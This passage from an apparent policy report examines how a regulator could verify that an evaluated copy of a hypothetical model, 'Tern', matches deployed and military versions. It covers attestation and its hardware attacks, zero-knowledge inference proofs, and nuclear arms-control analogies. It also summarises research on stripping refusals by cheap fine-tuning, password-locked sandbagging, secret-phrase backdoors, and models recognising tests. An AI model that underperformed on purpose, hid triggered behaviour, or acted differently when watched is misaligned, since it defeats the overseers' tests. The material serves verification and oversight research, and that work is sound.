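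Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a small model, a compressed Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, inside a trusted execution environment on Amazon's ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on a graphics chip, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. Their headline figure of 21.7 times compares the graphics chip with ordinary processors that lack this protection. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge exam, against 58.9% for the uncompressed version. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as low as five times on graphics chips that support the protection. But in 2025 the protection did not extend across several such chips, and Tern is too large for one. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) still calls it impractical to run large models entirely inside trusted execution environments, because of the memory limits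 and the loss of speed.

The security problems are worse than the cost. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. In both, the attacker inserts a small device between a computer's memory modules and their slots. The processor encrypts the memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. A TEE.fail attacker works out secrets from these repetitions, while a Battering RAM attacker makes several addresses point to one place in memory. Fixing this weakness requires changing the processor.

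An attacker needs physical access for this, so a well-guarded data centre is much safer. But if the test takes place at Larkfield, the inspected party guards the building. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), NVIDIA does not claim that its protection for graphics chips stops sophisticated physical attacks either. Baker and colleagues think current versions are probably hackable, although the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has used some of them in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

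A rival state would also have to trust the American manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware, so that each side can rely on the signature it trusts. But one compromised processor could leak the weights or the questions. For a copy of a frontier model, attestation is therefore best used in addition to guarded premises, not instead of them.

### Comparing answers

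The inspector could send the same questions to the evaluation copy and to the model on sale, and compare the answers. This needs no special hardware. If someone has swapped in a model that answers 1% of questions differently, 300 questions have a 95% chance of including at least one of those.

Genuine copies of a model can also give different outputs, because most services choose each token partly at random and the hardware affects the results, as it does when an inspector reruns training. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that after a model was converted to whole-number arithmetic, its most likely next token matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions in a standard set of texts. An inspector has to allow for such differences, and a lightly fine-tuned model may fall within the allowance. A model that behaves differently only when it is given a secret phrase would pass any test that doesn't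 include the phrase.

Researchers have tried to get more certainty with little computation. *DiFR* (2025), which is about checking answers that vary from run to run, distinguishes cryptographic proofs from checks on a model's internal activity and checks on how it chooses tokens. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a fast cryptographic method in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values of its calculation, then reveals the values along one path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12 milliseconds. An older system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to produce a full proof for a model with 7 billion weights. But checking one path could miss a change elsewhere, and each proof reveals some of the weights to the checker.

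### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Here the statement would be that the committed weights produce a given answer to a given question. The prover turns every step of the calculation into equations and commits to the intermediate values. Random challenges then test the equations, and a false step would fail nearly all of the challenges. Under standard assumptions, Solberg puts the chance of a false proof passing in his system at about 1 in 10³¹.

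Until recently such proofs were far too slow. According to *DiFR*, zkLLM took 803 seconds for a single pass through a model of 13 billion weights. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which it had built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model of 400 billion weights that uses about 17 billion for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports these results on one NVIDIA H100:

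- The prover handled about 110 tokens a second.
- The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens took up 18.78 megabytes, and a computer without a graphics chip checked it in about 17 seconds.
- Committing to the weights took 39 minutes and covered about 16 million requests.
- Proving took 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally.

An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve would take about nine seconds. An overhead of 72 to 94 times is too high for most public services but acceptable for an inspection. A thousand questions of 1,024 tokens each would occupy one chip for about 2.6 hours, and checking the proofs one after another would take less than five hours.

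FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so it could not cover a test in which the model spends hours on a piece of software. Sable handles up to 16,384 tokens, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that a company's secret weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, and he recommends Sable for models with published weights. Anthropic has also warned, according to Infobae, that the time FlashProve takes to produce a proof might reveal something about the weights.

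Both systems cover a whole-number version of the model, not the version that companies normally run. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's whole-number model at every token. Solberg cites Anthropic's measurement that the two versions' top choices for the next token differed at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Even at the lower rate, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than once in a thousand times, if the differences were independent. A mismatch is therefore not evidence of cheating. Testers can avoid the problem by testing the whole-number version, but the results then apply to that version rather than the one companies normally run. Solberg found that his whole-number versions of two newer models scored within about two percentage points of the originals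 on two standard exams.

Anthropic does not promise that its paper, the formally checked protocol and the program that runs all match. Someone would have to compare them by hand before a regulator relied on the system.

| Method | What it establishes about the civilian copy | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | The file is exactly the one the company committed to | Less than an hour on an ordinary computer | Leaves out the surrounding software |
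| Attestation | A particular program ran with particular weights | About 48 times the price of a graphics chip in a small prototype | Physical attacks, trust in the manufacturer |
| Comparing answers | The copy and the model on sale behave alike on the chosen questions | The price of the questions | Misses small or deliberately hidden changes |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights produced a particular answer | 72 to 94 times the normal chip time | Short texts, whole-number version only |

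### Why none of this reaches the classified network

Each method in the table checks a file the inspector can examine or a calculation the inspector can follow. Baker and colleagues distinguish checking declared uses of computing from ruling out undeclared ones, and a perfect match for the evaluation copy helps only with the declared uses. Larkfield could still give the regulator the true Tern and give the ministry a stronger model.

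The ministry could use the same tools on its own machines, but they would establish much less there. Fine-tuning changes the fingerprint, so a fine-tuned classified version of Tern would not match the commitment even if the ministry were acting honestly. A processor on the classified network could sign a statement about the weights it had loaded, but the ministry would have to release the statement, which would cover only one machine at one time. A FlashProve check needs the question and the answer as well as the commitment, and on a classified network the question and answer are usually secret.

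If the ministry gave permission, the most useful statement would probably be that a machine had started from weights matching Larkfield's commitment before any fine-tuning. This would link the two versions at delivery, but it could not show that the ministry had no other model.

### Missiles that looked alike

Test results can reveal secrets even if the weights stay secure. Arms inspectors had a similar problem when they had to measure weapons without learning how the weapons worked.

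The INF Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile and allowed the SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the two as identical from the outside, which was roughly true once they were in their launch canisters. The SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 one. Warheads give off neutrons, so inspectors could tell which missile was inside a closed canister by measuring the neutrons outside it. These measurements disclosed little about how a warhead works, so the Soviet side could accept them.

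Baker found no known major failure in the inspection systems of the INF treaty or the two START treaties, although weaker nuclear inspection systems had missed serious violations. Fujimoto and Benz warn that AI has no equivalent of the neutron reading. Researchers are studying what the internal parts of a model do, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. The warning applies to what a model can do but not to which model it is, because a fingerprint identifies a file far more precisely than any radiation reading identifies a missile.

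### The Trilateral Initiative

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began working on a way to inspect plutonium from dismantled warheads. The material's shape and exact composition were secret, and the two governments could not let international inspectors learn how to build a bomb. The engineers' answer was an information barrier. Detectors measured a closed container, a shielded computer compared the readings with agreed limits, and the inspector saw only a pass or fail light for each of three properties:

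- The container held plutonium.
- The plutonium was of weapons grade, which the engineers judged from the proportions of two of its isotopes.
- Its mass was above an agreed minimum.

Each side had reason to distrust a barrier built by the other. The host could include a switch that always produced a pass, and the inspectors could include a hidden recorder. Engineers tried to solve this problem by keeping the equipment simple, examining it together and testing it on unclassified material with known properties. They produced prototypes, but the initiative ended in 2002 and neither country ever used the system to put classified material under inspection.

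Baker and colleagues describe a similar conflict in confidential AI tests. A company may worry that hidden test questions are designed to extract its model's weights, but showing it the questions would let it prepare the model to pass. Their main solution is to limit the output to something like "pass" or "fail", which leaves little room to leak other information.

### Attributes and templates for weights

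The Trilateral Initiative tested for attributes, a few agreed properties that any genuine item should have. Nuclear engineers also developed template comparison, in which they record the radiation signature of one item that everyone accepts as genuine, keep the recording behind a barrier, and compare later items with it. A template can catch a fake that would pass a few simple tests, but the recording is secret.

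A template for model weights is easy to make. Tern's fingerprint serves as one and can be public, and rerunning segments of the declared training run gives evidence that the fingerprinted weights came from that run. Any change to the file produces a mismatch, so the template can identify the evaluation copy but cannot show whether a modified model is still harmless.

Attributes would suit modified models better, but they are much harder to define. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, while chemical inspectors check whether a substance is present. AI inspectors could use attributes such as "trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP" or "refuses at least 99% of these requests", each with its own test.

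The nuclear tests also had an advantage over capability tests, because the host wanted to show that plutonium was present, and a large mass of plutonium is hard to fake. An AI company under a capability limit wants to show that an ability is absent. A model may fail a chemistry test because it lacks the ability or because it is deliberately underperforming.

### What a copy reveals

Testers learn most from a copy without safeguards. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had given versions of its models with some safeguards removed to AISI and let the institute switch individual protections on and off. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. These tests distinguish a model's capabilities from its refusals, and the capabilities are usually more relevant for a military version.

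Refusals are easy to remove. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples for less than $0.20, and the model began to comply with harmful requests. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in each of 13 open models depended largely on a single pattern of internal activity. Removing it stopped most refusals and hardly affected other abilities. Both studies tested older models. Companies have since added protections, but many of these are separate filters that a government customer could leave out.

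Training Tern on ten examples of 500 tokens, repeated ten times, would take about 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, about a four-millionth of the reporting amount for later training. The regulator should therefore assume that the ministry can remove Tern's refusals at any time. If the evaluation copy can plan a cyberattack with its safeguards off, the ministry's version almost certainly can too.

This supports the ministry's objection, because the test reveals something about a military system. But that information comes from the civilian training run, and the copy does not contain the ministry's own fine-tuning.

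Some useful results from a classified test can be shared safely. Specialists from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Claude in a top secret environment in 2024. They then worked with Anthropic on a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The NNSA contributed a list of warning signs in a form that engineers without clearances could use. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that the classifier was 96% accurate in early tests and was already running on Claude's traffic. The test questions and detailed findings stayed secret.

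This is a good precedent for an information barrier, but an inspection would be harder. Anthropic and the NNSA wanted the same outcome, and the public has to rely on their account of the accuracy. An inspector whose finding could lose Larkfield its licence would face more resistance.

### Why a pass is not a guarantee

A test can prove that Tern exceeds a limit but not that it stays below one. If Tern fails a task in all 100 attempts, its true success rate in that set-up is probably below 3%, because a model that succeeded 3% of the time would fail 100 times in a row only about 5% of the time. Better instructions, more computing time or additional tools might raise the rate. Scher and Thiergart add that testers may lack the resources or access to find a model's best performance, that someone may discover a better technique later, and that the developer or the model may underperform on purpose.

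Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to show that testers have drawn out everything a sufficiently advanced model can do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of their paper says that in 2026 models were still improving faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

Testers can narrow the gap by fine-tuning the copy on the task they care about. In 2024 Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden ability without the password. This requires changing the model's weights, which a trusted execution environment that runs a fixed list of approved tests would not allow. Neutral premises are better for this, since both sides can watch the fine-tuning and the weights don't have to leave the building. The agreement would have to state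 how much fine-tuning is fair, because with enough of it the testers would be measuring the effects of their own training instead of Tern's.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell transcripts of tests from those of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human readers. Stronger models have appeared since. A test in a sealed room is especially easy to recognise, because the model's web searches fail and the people it writes to do not exist. Testers could replay real conversations with the names changed, but a long task with many tools is much harder to disguise. The problem is worst for tests of behaviour, such as whether Tern obeys its instructions when nobody seems to be watching.

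The results also go out of date. By 30 September Larkfield had trained the civilian version with another 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, so a test of the June copy no longer described the model on sale. The regulator could repeat a short version of the test whenever Larkfield publishes a new commitment. New software around the weights can also make the same file more capable, so a result can go out of date even if the fingerprint hasn't changed. Each round of fine-tuning makes the June result less informative about the ministry's version, and the regulator cannot tell how quickly this happens.

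Finally, publishing the results may be dangerous. A published "fail" on a test of biological weapons knowledge would show thieves which model to steal. A detailed score would reveal more, and repeated pass-or-fail results at different thresholds would eventually reveal the score, just as repeated yes-or-no questions would reveal a computing total. The regulator could give Larkfield the full result first and allow time for a repair before publishing anything, but the repair would reach only the civilian version. If the ministry runs Tern as the Pentagon ran Claude Gov, Larkfield cannot update the ministry's copy, so the regulator would also have to warn the ministry and wait until it had dealt with the same weakness.
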